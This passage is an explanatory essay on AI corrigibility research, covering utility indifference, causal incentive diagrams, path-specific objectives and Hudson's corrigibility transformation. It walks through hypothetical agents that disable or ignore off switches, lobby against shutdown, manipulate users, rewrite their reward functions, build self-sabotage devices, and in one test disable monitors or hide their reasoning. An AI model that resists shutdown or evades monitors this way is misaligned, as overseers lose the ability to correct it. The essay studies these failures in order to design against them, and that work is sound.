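Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an agent about to start a construction project. The agent has to write software to control the heavy machinery, and it can write either a version that safely stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button or a version that ignores the button.

Suppose both versions are worth 100 in normal operation. After someone presses the off switch, the first has a shutdown value of 0, while the second has one of −1,000 because the machines keep running.

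| | Obeys the button | Ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses (U_N) | 100 | 100 |
| Value if somebody presses (U_S) | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction, f | 100 | 1,100 |
| Corrected value after a press | 100 | 100 |
| Value to the agent when choosing | 100 | 100 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the damage, so the two designs tie exactly, whether the chance of a press is 1% or 99%. Of the two safety claims, therefore, only the weak one is true of this agent. Which design it chooses could depend on the order in which it happened to consider them.

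If ignoring the button makes the second design slightly more efficient, so that it is worth 100.001 in normal operation, the correction rises to 1,100.001. The agent then values that design at 100.001 and chooses it every time, even though it is unsafe. By Theorem 6 of the paper, the agent accepts any loss in U_S, however large, for any gain in U_N, however small. Writing and testing the code that makes machines stop takes effort, so in practice the unsafe design may often have a slightly higher U_N.

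The agent can also disable the button without any interest in doing so. If the programmers use a remote-controlled arm to press it, an agent that makes paperclips might take the arm apart for the metal.

A small penalty can also lead an agent to accept shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines a naive version of indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals what the agent would expect to receive once it has reached the button. The agent may still go around the button or turn itself into an agent that has none. In one example, avoiding the button carries a slight penalty, so the agent lets people shut it down. The paper describes this as too brittle to rely on, and suggests setting the shutdown reward to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

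Soares and colleagues see a conflict between their fourth and fifth desiderata. An agent that behaves exactly like a maximizer of U_N until someone presses the shutdown button has to take the extra 0.001. Telling it to preserve its shutdown behavior above all else isn't a good solution either, because it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) meets the other four desiderata but needs an extension to meet the fourth.

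Sources disagree about whether Armstrong's original proposal has the same flaw. Soares and colleagues write that it doesn't, but that it leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Arbital says it does, and traces the flaw to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. An action that makes shutdown go worse lowers the utility being subtracted, so the agent gets a bigger bonus.

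### A coin and a mechanical arm

The correction also causes a failure that does not depend on tie-breaking. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that will press the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, E[U_N | no press] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The agent strictly prefers to build the arm, so no tie-breaking rule would stop it.

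The agent behaves as if a commitment to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. It may take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. Soares and colleagues warn that if it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment so that people will press it. It also has an incentive to interfere with people who would shut it down after good news.

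An agent behaves similarly if its calculations give the button press a fixed probability. In an example from Arbital, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent always treats the chance of a button press as 25%. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a collision had fallen to 25%.

Holtman reproduces the coin problem in the car factory. In one time step, the agent can build an arm and gamble. If it wins, it makes 20 cars instead of the usual 10, and if it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. Holtman tried probabilities of winning from 30% to 70%, and the agent with a correction modeled on that of Soares and colleagues gambled at all of them.

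Holtman's own correction starts its calculation at the press instead of going back to the previous step. With it, an agent declines the gamble at 30% and 40% and accepts it at 60% and 70%. At 50% the agent is indifferent, because an even chance of 20 cars is worth the same as ten. The correction removes the incentive to take bad gambles, but the agent still ignores the arm. Holtman's remedy is to make arms take a lot of resources to build and let the agent take the same gamble without one.

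Reasoning about the case in which nobody presses the button also breaks down when the agent is certain that a press is coming, because that case then has a probability of zero and its average utility is undefined. Armstrong foresaw this in 2010 and recommended making the outcome depend on something unpredictable, such as a quantum measurement. Holtman's simulated agents often predict the press with certainty, so the simulator had to substitute an arbitrary value of zero, and the agent went back to lobbying.

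### Ties in the car factory

With Holtman's correction, the agent stops lobbying at every level of lobbying power in the comparison, from 0.2 to 5 steps per act. Some actions still tie. In the theory, the agent breaks these ties by an undefined rule, while the simulator lists all the tied actions. To calculate what a future version of the agent will achieve, the simulator assumes that this version will take the tied action that is worst by the current agent's reward function. This resembles the pessimistic approach to Stackelberg games.

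Some of the simulator's results therefore come as pairs of action traces, which list what the agent does step by step. In one set of runs, the agent can change its own reward for electric cars before the press without losing any production, while petrol cars are still worth 2.

| New reward for an electric car | Optimal courses of action |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 | Two: keep the old reward function, or change it |
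| 2.0 | One: keep it |
| 2.5 or 3.0 | One: keep it |

If the new reward for electric cars were 1.5, the agent would go on building petrol cars, so it values making the change and not making it equally. If the new reward were 2.5, the agent would switch to electric cars, which are worth only 1 by its current standards, so it doesn't make the change.

At 2.0 the altered agent would be indifferent between the two kinds of car, so the result depends on how it would break the tie. The simulator assumes that it would build electric cars, which makes the change look like a loss. If it built petrol cars instead, nothing would be lost, and the simulator would have listed two courses here as well. The pessimistic assumption makes the simulated agent more careful about rewriting itself than an agent with an undefined tie-breaking rule might be.

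Holtman also disputes part of what Soares and colleagues concluded. Their agent has what Holtman calls a "Platonic" reward function, which lies outside the world the agent acts in, so nothing in that world can alter it. Such an agent has no reason to protect its shutdown behavior because it can't lose that behavior. Holtman's agent stores its reward function inside the world. Holtman proves that such an agent has an incentive to preserve the part of its reward function that governs its behavior after the button is pressed, as long as there is some chance of a press.

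The reason is the term that the correction subtracts. After a press, the agent's total is what its future version actually earns under the shutdown reward, plus a bonus, minus what a faithful future version would have earned. Suppose a faithful version would earn 50. If the agent has kept its reward function, it earns 50 and the correction subtracts 50, which leaves only the bonus. If it has changed itself into something that earns only 30, the correction still subtracts 50, so the agent ends up 20 worse off.

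This answers only part of the objection. A separate machine that ignores the button is part of the agent's environment, so it reduces by the same amount what the agent earns after a press and what a faithful version would have earned, and the two still cancel. In one such case from the simulations, the agent can build a second assembly line for petrol cars and choose, at the same cost, a controller that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it.

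Without any correction, the agent strictly prefers the safer line, the one it can stop, because petrol cars built after the press count against it. It also lobbies. With the correction, it stops lobbying but becomes indifferent between the two lines.

A related run has the strict form of the problem. At the tenth step, the agent will lose its ability to build electric cars unless it gives up one car at the third step. The corrected agent won't give up the car, so after the press it builds electric cars until the tenth step and then builds nothing.

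To deal with both cases, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent pursuing the shutdown reward could earn less than a set minimum. The corrected agent then builds the line that it can stop, giving up the one car. The penalty applies regardless of when people press the button, so it creates no reason to lobby. Applying only 90% of the correction instead also makes the agent build the line that it can stop, but gives it a weak incentive to lobby.

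Neither method covers a production line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For that case, Holtman relies on the expectation that a capable agent will usually have an incentive to keep control of the agents it builds.

In some runs the agent removes the correction from its reward function altogether. A creature that Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offers it free petrol cars for doing so. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to have its off switch pressed later. No tie is involved, because the agent values the six cars more than keeping the correction. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because its assumption of modification independence fails when rewriting the reward function makes cars appear.

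With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent requires many more cars before it accepts a change. It refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. But if the penalty is too high, the agent will devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It also becomes easier to blackmail. If someone threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars, it will hand them over even if the threat isn't very credible.

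The minus sign also causes another problem. If a device could detect which reward function the agent is running, the agent would gain by building one that sabotages electric-car production whenever it detects the shutdown reward function on its own. Because the real agent runs the full, combined function, the device would go off only in the agent's calculation of what it could have earned under the shutdown reward, which would lower the amount subtracted. In simulation, the agent builds the device and lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and gives a more complicated correction that prevents it.

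Holtman's proof that the agent is corrigible holds only if the designers have built in the right kind of rule for breaking ties. Among equally good actions, the agent must choose one that leaves the reward function exactly as it is, whenever such an action exists. The choice must also be deterministic. For example, the agent could take the shortest sequence of commands and settle any remaining ties alphabetically.

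For the second and third desiderata, Holtman relies partly on hardware that makes tampering with the button use up resources. In one design, a remote center keeps sending the agent signed messages that permit normal operation, and people press the button by telling the center to stop. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and either would leave it with fewer resources for making cars.

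### What indifference leaves unprotected

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares several proposals for keeping people in control by whether they produce three properties. An agent is obedient if it shuts down whenever the person asks. It ensures vigilance if the person asks for a shutdown whenever that would be better than letting the agent continue. It is cautious if shutting it down would do no harm, which prevents it from making itself indispensable. The paper proves that an agent with all three properties has an expected value of at least zero for the person.

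According to Carey and Everitt, a utility-indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment needed only during shutdown, to make sure it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid building other agents that resist correction.

Utility indifference is provably enough under two demanding conditions. Every first step that maximizes the normal reward, given that no shutdown request comes, must leave the person vigilant and the agent able to obey later. The machine-controls example violates the second condition, because one of the maximizing steps is to choose the design that ignores the button, and afterwards the agent can't obey.

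An alternative called causal indifference needs much weaker assumptions, and its proof of obedience assumes only that at least one obedient policy exists. The agent adds the normal reward it would get if something outside its control prevented a shutdown request to the shutdown reward it would get if something outside its control caused one. It can't gain by influencing the request, because the calculation fixes the request in advance, but it must prepare for both cases. The design that obeys the button now scores 100 + 0 = 100, while the one that ignores it scores 100.001 − 1,000 = −899.999, so the agent strictly prefers the design that obeys.

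The same change produces a tie in the coin problem. If something outside the agent's control keeps the button unpressed, the coin still lands heads only half the time, so the normal reward is 5 with or without the arm. If the arm also makes no difference to the shutdown reward, the agent is indifferent about building it, and would not build it if doing so reduced its reward at all.

Causal indifference still doesn't stop an AI from manipulating the person. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the person wants the AI to shut down half the time, and the AI earns more reward if it manipulates the person, who may then fail to ask for shutdown. Agents with either kind of indifference manipulate the person and then obey whatever request follows. The person's expected utility is −¼, which is less than shutting down would have given. The agents strictly prefer to manipulate, so no tie-breaking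 rule would change their choice here either.

### Indifference and sensible bets

An agent that ignores the real chance of shutdown will also make poor decisions about anything connected with it. A proof from online discussion of the shutdown problem shows that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. It concerns an event, such as a press, and two conditions that seem reasonable:

- **Sensible bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
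- **Weak indifference.** If one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. Otherwise it would be giving up utility to change the event's probability.

Suppose Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive peacemaker, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 extra to carry a bet against the country he visits. A winning bet pays 1.

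| Action | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit Northland, bet on Northland | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Visit Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Southland | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The sensible-bets condition requires the agent to prefer the second action to the first, since both give Northland the same chance and the second is worth more. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third to the second, because the second is 0.1 worse whoever wins. The sensible-bets condition also requires it to prefer the fourth to the third, and weak indifference requires it to prefer the first to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so no consistent agent can meet both conditions here. A similar example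 exists for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

The agent that Soares and colleagues describe stays indifferent to its off switch, but it makes terrible bets. Suppose it values paperclips, and someone offers it a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the switch and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent considers only what happens if nobody presses the switch, so it accepts the bet no matter how likely somebody is to press it.

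The agent could toss a coin between the second and fourth actions, which would give Northland an even chance. This is optimal only because both actions are worth 0.8. If one were worth 0.801, the agent would do better to choose it every time.

A more serious objection is that designers may not want the sensible-bets condition. An AI trying to improve human intelligence could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that makes people smarter but also makes them love the AI too much to shut it down. If both plans made a press of the off switch almost impossible and the virus got results sooner, the condition would require the AI to prefer the virus. This is because the condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on how the AI made it unlikely.

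The proof also rules out only agents that meet both conditions in every possible situation. A useful agent could violate one condition in limited, predictable ways, for example by making bad bets about its own shutdown and about little else.

An agent that gives up sensible bets can still face ties. Suppose it gives each side's victory a weight of one half, whatever the real chances are. The four actions are then worth 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, so visiting Northland and betting on Northland ties with visiting Southland and betting on Southland. The agent is indifferent to who wins the war, but its tie-breaking rule determines whether Northland's chance of winning is 10% or 90%.

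## Having no incentive to do harm and having an incentive to avoid it

Utility indifference deals with one thing that an agent might try to influence, whether its off switch is pressed. Designers also worry about agents influencing many other things, such as the opinions of a website's users or the program that calculates the agent's reward. Causal influence diagrams offer a general way to check whether an agent has an incentive to influence a particular part of its surroundings. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, the check doesn't require fully understanding how the system works inside. But an agent with no incentive to do harm may also have no incentive to avoid it, and then the outcome can depend on how it breaks ties.

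### Drawing a decision problem

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a recent paper that uses these diagrams, calls them chance variables, decisions and utilities. Chance variables are facts about the environment, decisions are what the agent chooses, and utilities are what it tries to maximize. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. The warehouse robot's diagram could look like this:

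route → arrival time → reward

route → off switch

The second line stops at the switch because the robot's objective doesn't depend on it. The diagram shows what can affect what, but not by how much. To calculate anything, researchers add a formula for each node other than the decision and a probability for each random event.

### Facts that an agent must respond to

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and three others, defines two incentives in these models. A fact has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to it, which means that changing the fact would change the agent's decision in some circumstances. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores the fact, but others may still respond to it.

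In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) describes a university that predicts applicants' grades and doesn't want to treat them differently by gender or race. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this example, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects later grades, but gender has no effect on grades. Gender therefore has no response incentive, and at least one optimal predictor ignores it.

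Suppose each student from one school is equally likely to get an A or a B, and the predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Predicting an A for all of them scores 0.5 on average. Predicting an A for the men and a B for the women also scores 0.5, so this predictor is optimal too, although it discriminates by gender.

Race can have a response incentive, because it affects which high school an applicant attends, and the high school is useful information for the predictor. Carey's remedy is to hide the high school from the predictor. In this diagram, race then cannot affect the prediction, so no policy can respond to it, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The university could get the same guarantee for gender by hiding gender too, without losing accuracy.

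Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example on an instruction to shut down, because every optimal policy would then respond to the instruction. The incentive is necessary for obedience but doesn't guarantee it, since running away when told to shut down is also a response.

### Facts that an agent gains by controlling

The other incentive in *Agent Incentives* is the **instrumental control incentive**. To test for one on a variable X, imagine that the agent makes its usual decision, but X takes the value that a different decision would have given it. If this changes the agent's expected reward, then the agent's influence on X matters to its success. There is a control incentive if this is true of every optimal policy. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spell out the condition: for every optimal policy π\*, there must be some information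 s that the agent could have, and some alternative decision d, such that

E[U with X set to X_d | s] ≠ E[U | s]

Here U is the total reward, X_d is the value that X would take after decision d, and both averages assume that the agent follows π\*.

The words "every optimal policy" matter when policies tie. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that earns 1 if a user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. Each user prefers either comedy or drama, and the system knows which. Users watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The system therefore has two optimal deterministic policies: showing users what they like and showing everyone addictive content.

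Suppose we add a variable for whether the user gets hooked, and addictive content works only by hooking people. Without hooked users, the addictive policy's reward would fall to 0, while the helpful policy's reward would stay the same because its users would watch anyway. Since one optimal policy gains nothing by hooking users, there is no control incentive on this variable, even though the system might still follow the addictive policy and hook every user.

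Ward and colleagues' definition of intent is more useful here because it applies to the policy the agent actually follows. When the alternative is always showing comedy, a system that always shows addictive content intends, by this definition, to hook the drama lovers, because comedy would do just as well if it hooked them too.

Designers can often rule out a control incentive from a diagram, without any numbers. A control incentive on X can exist only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the reward. The incentive may still be absent when there is such a path, as with the hooked users. Carey proves that without such a path, the reward stays the same when X takes the value that another decision would have given it, so no policy gains by controlling X. This holds for any policy, optimal or not, which is more than the definition requires. The corresponding proof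 for response incentives is weaker because it shows only that at least one optimal policy ignores the fact in question.

*MONA* (2025) applies this test to a training method that judges each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An agent trained this way has no control incentive over the states and rewards that follow its action, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all of them.

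The test can show that an agent gains nothing by changing something, but the agent may still change it. No causal path runs from the off switch to the warehouse robot's reward, so the robot gains nothing by breaking the switch, but it will still break the switch if it takes route B.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The car doesn't affect the payment, so Bob has no control incentive over it. But if a fire is the only way to get the money and always spreads to the car, every optimal policy destroys the car. So the absence of a control incentive doesn't establish even the weak safety claim, that at least one optimal policy is safe.

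Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised a similar objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*. The framework's creators agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect without having a control incentive on it. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this distinction clearer.

Carey's thesis also defines an **impact incentive**, which covers side effects. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent gains from the change. The graphical test is also broader, requiring only that the decision can affect both the variable and the reward, even if the variable doesn't affect the reward.

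| Possible harm | Control incentive | Impact incentive | Optimal policies that cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's off switch breaks | No | No | Some |
| Users get hooked | No | No | Some |
| Alice's car burns | No | Yes | All |

The baselines for this table are taking route A, showing people what they like, and not lighting the fire. The first two rows have no impact incentive because one optimal policy in each leaves things as they were, which again supports only the weak claim.

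### Rewarding only some effects of an action

Designers can remove a control incentive by changing what the agent maximizes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts by separating out the "delicate" parts of the world. It is hard to say what reward these parts should carry, and an agent that deliberately tries to influence them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

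A **path-specific objective** rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Let Z be the delicate part and Z_default the way it would develop if the agent took some default action. An ordinary agent values action a by the reward it expects, including any reward that comes from a's effect on Z. A path-specific agent calculates the reward from a as if Z would follow Z_default whatever the agent did. This cuts every path from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive on Z.

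Designers have to estimate Z_default without letting it depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. They can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or hold Z at its present value. Several earlier proposals are versions of this method, including some intended to stop agents from tampering with their own reward functions.

In an example from the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's post, a website suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click on. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but reading it makes them love pandas so much that they click on every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that has to assume the user's tastes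 won't change calculates only 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

This depends on the 40%. The table shows what happens if the first panda post is more attractive.

| Chance of a click on the first panda post | Actual clicks from pandas | Clicks from pandas if tastes stayed fixed | Clicks from cats | Path-specific agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.97 | Cats |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Either |
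| 60% | 3.0 | 1.38 | 0.97 | Pandas |

The agent has no control incentive on the user's tastes in any row. At 50%, the tie-breaking rule determines whether the user ends up obsessed with pandas. At 60%, the user ends up obsessed under every optimal policy. If the posts were political and the most interesting ones were also radicalizing, the agent would radicalize its users even though it calculated no gain from their new views.

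Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called **stability**. The delicate part of the world is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, so an agent that isn't trying to influence it will probably do no harm. They compare a system that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but not when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. A path-specific objective only stops the agent from looking for the right places to press, so whether the result is safe depends on how stable the delicate part of the world is.

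### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two small experiments. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns the agent only 1 because it takes so long. The short path would earn it 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path. The experiment also has a true measure of success, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 11 for barging.

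| Agent | Behavior | Ordinary reward | True measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

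The payoffs listed for this experiment include no cost for delay, which could create a tie. If later rewards count in full, barging first and then taking the long path is also worth 1 to the agent, because it calculates as if the person were still standing on the path. An agent that broke the tie by barging would then find the short path open and take it, for a true score of −1. A discount factor of 0.99 per step would prevent the tie by reducing the value of barging first to 0.99.

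In the third row, the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. After such an accident it takes the short path, which raises its average ordinary reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. Once the agent has lost 11 points for barging, taking the short path brings its true score to −1, while the long path would leave it at −10.

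This agent has no reason to cause the accident or to prevent it. Suppose it could move more carefully and never push anyone by mistake, but doing so would lower its score by 0.01. Its objective doesn't include the effects of its actions on the person's position, so it would not take the extra care. An agent with even a small incentive to keep people out of the river would accept the lower score.

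### Drifting tastes

The second experiment used a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The system received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the types of article the system showed them. Each recommender was a small neural network, and every ten training steps, copies of the best ones replaced the worst.

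Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty by giving good service. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed: holding them at their starting values, simulating a recommender that chose at random, and assuming that each user came to like their favorite topic slightly more at every step. All three made preferences drift more slowly than ordinary training did, averaged over 100 random seeds. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

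Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, because simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often, so it changes their tastes faster even if it has no incentive to. A rival method, which kept moving recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually it made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

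The researchers wrote the rule that makes the simulated users like what they see, so the simulation isn't evidence of how quickly real people's tastes change. It does show that removing an incentive can leave much of the harm in place when the system isn't stable.

### Can designers rely on stability?

The alternative is to give the agent an incentive to avoid harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this would be easy in the river example, where a penalty of 11 would stop the agent from barging. They intend their method for cases where nobody can write such a penalty. There may be no acceptable ranking of political opinions to build into a reward, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. If the delicate part is the reward program itself, an agent that altered it could also remove the penalty for doing so.

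Penalizing any change in users' opinions gives an agent an incentive to keep those opinions fixed. If it loses reward whenever users change their minds, it would gain by hiding news that might persuade them. A path-specific objective avoids this because the agent gains nothing from changing users' opinions or from keeping them fixed. That seems a good reason to prefer it where people disagree about the right outcome.

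The main objection is that stability is hard to prove. A single example of ordinary behavior with bad results shows that a system is unstable. But no proof of stability can cover every behavior, because if deliberate action can do harm, some possible behavior does harm. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is an empirical matter and comes in degrees. They think it may be reasonable to assume it for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that calculates reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The second suggestion is less convincing for a recommender that millions of people use every day, since slight pushes in the same direction could add up. They left for future work the side effects that the objective itself encourages. Carey's impact incentive defines these, but the thesis still describes the question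 of when delicate variables can withstand unintentional influence as open.

Estimating what would have happened is also difficult. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effect that a path-specific objective is supposed to reward. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Armstrong and Gorman show how this can go wrong in a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The system can match a new player against a stronger opponent who carries either an ordinary longsword or an expensive, flashy mace. The weapons are equally good, but players who lose to the mace overrate it and buy one. They also gain some skill with a mace. The designers tell the system to predict what players would buy if they kept their new skills but their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

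The system has never seen a player with the new skills and the old opinion, so two models fit its data equally well, which is a training tie. In the first model, players buy maces because they overrate them, and in the second, because they know how to use them. Under the first, the system expects players with the old opinion to buy the cheaper longsword, so it has no incentive to match them against the mace. Under the second, it expects them to buy the mace and keeps manipulating them.

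More data might include a few players who have the new skills and the old opinion, but they could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on such players. Armstrong and Gorman suggest fixing the outcome of a random future event instead, as Armstrong's original indifference proposal did, because such an event is independent of everything the agent does now.

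## Breaking ties with a bonus or a ranking of goals

Designers who know which of the tied options is safe can write that knowledge into the objective. They can add a small reward for the safe option, or rank several goals so that a lower goal decides only between options that tie on the higher ones.

A bonus of 0.5 for arriving with the off switch working would raise the warehouse robot's route A to 10.5 and leave route B at 10, so every optimal policy would take A. But the designers would have to think of the switch and choose carefully what earns the bonus, since a fixed reward for shutting down can lead an agent to provoke people into shutting it down.

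### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (current version August 2026), Rubi Hudson proposes a bonus that an agent can't collect by provoking people. The bonus rewards the agent for accepting updates, which are changes to its goal, including shutdown, that people send through a designated channel.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. The direct path goes over a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables the tile. Suppose the direct path is worth 20 if the agent completes it, the detour to the button is worth 16 because it takes longer, and the tile sends a request 90% of the time. An agent that has to obey requests expects only 2 from the direct path, so it takes the detour.

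The transformation removes this incentive in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action now has two parts: a base action, such as a move, and a choice to accept or refuse. Under the original goal the detour becomes pointless, because the agent can walk straight to the target and refuse any request.
2. Reward each action as if the agent had refused. The reward is the total that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the base action, refused any update and kept pursuing that goal. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action, before carrying it out, and gives later rewards no weight. Accepting and refusing are now exactly tied.
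3. Add a bonus, δ, for accepting.

If Q(s, a, refuse) is the total from step 2 for base action a in situation s, the agent's reward is Q(s, a, refuse) + δ for accepting and Q(s, a, refuse) for refusing. With δ = 1, the example looks like this:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Direct path, accept | 2 | 21 |
| Detour, refuse | 16 | 16 |
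| Detour, accept | 16 | 17 |

The agent now takes the direct path and accepts shutdown. Every optimal policy accepts updates, because a policy that refused one could gain δ by accepting it. Both routes earn the same δ, so even a very large bonus doesn't change which one the agent takes. The agent earns δ for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by causing requests.

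Hudson calls a goal corrigible if making it certain to survive every update wouldn't change the agent's best actions. The transformation produces a corrigible goal from any original goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Hudson also proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance before the first update request, if an action has the same results whichever of the two goals the agent has.

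### Tests in two gridworlds

In Hudson's first experiment, a small neural network has to guide an agent across two tiles. Each tile shuts the agent down with 90% probability unless the agent has pressed that tile's button. The agent can refuse requests from one tile, a designated channel, and should disable the other tile, which is not a designated channel. Reaching the target is worth 32, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, and δ is 8. Training started with 512 episodes demonstrating good routes in which the agent refused shutdown, and continued with 1,024 episodes of the agent's own attempts. Hudson repeated this with 64 random seeds and compared five kinds of training.

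| Training | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only designated tile active |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 92% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 8% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 8% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 2% |

Since the tile sends a request only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every request. When the designated tile was off, they always reached the target. The agents that couldn't refuse instead disabled the designated tile in 63% of runs when both tiles were active and in 80% when only the designated tile was active.

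The result for the reward of 128 is odd, because shutting down was then worth four times as much as reaching the target. An optimal agent would have accepted shutdown, and would even have kept stepping back onto the tile until a request came. The trained agents did neither, so they scored low because training failed to find the behavior the objective favored.

In the second experiment, the agent earns 1 for each fruit it picks. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggers an update, after which the agent picks only ripe fruit. With δ = 2 and 32 seeds, the transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was. Ordinary agents refused updates in about 95% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to leave supervised fruit alone, picking an average of 0.33 pieces per run where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents.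 A reward of 64 for each update worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

In a separate test, language models whose prompts described the transformed goal tried far less often to disable a monitor or hide their reasoning from it.

### Ties that the bonus leaves in place

The bonus breaks ties between accepting and refusing, but not between base actions. If the button lay on the direct path and pressing it took no time, the agent would value pressing it and leaving it alone equally, at 21 each. It might then disable the tile, which would stop requests from arriving even though the agent would still be willing to accept them.

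Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and advises building the update channel so that disrupting it always leaves the agent worse off. Holtman gave similar advice about buttons. Without this precaution, the warehouse robot may still drive through the cable to its off switch, because routes A and B are each worth 10 + δ after the transformation.

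Tied base actions also complicate the proof about performance. Suppose two corridors are each worth 20, and an inspector in one of them sends the agent an update. The original agent might break the tie by taking the corridor without the inspector, while the transformed agent takes the other and receives an update much earlier. The two agents would then have earned different amounts by their first update. Hudson's Theorem 3.1 therefore compares the original agent with a transformed policy that chooses each tied base action with the same probability as the original agent does. The claim about performance is true of at least one optimal policy, while the claim about accepting updates is true of all of them.

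### When a bonus is too small

A bonus can also be too small for the agent to detect. Suppose a safe and an unsafe option would tie without a bonus, and the agent estimates their values separately. A bonus of δ makes the safe option better by δ, but the estimated difference contains an error. If this error is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the unsafe option looks better with probability

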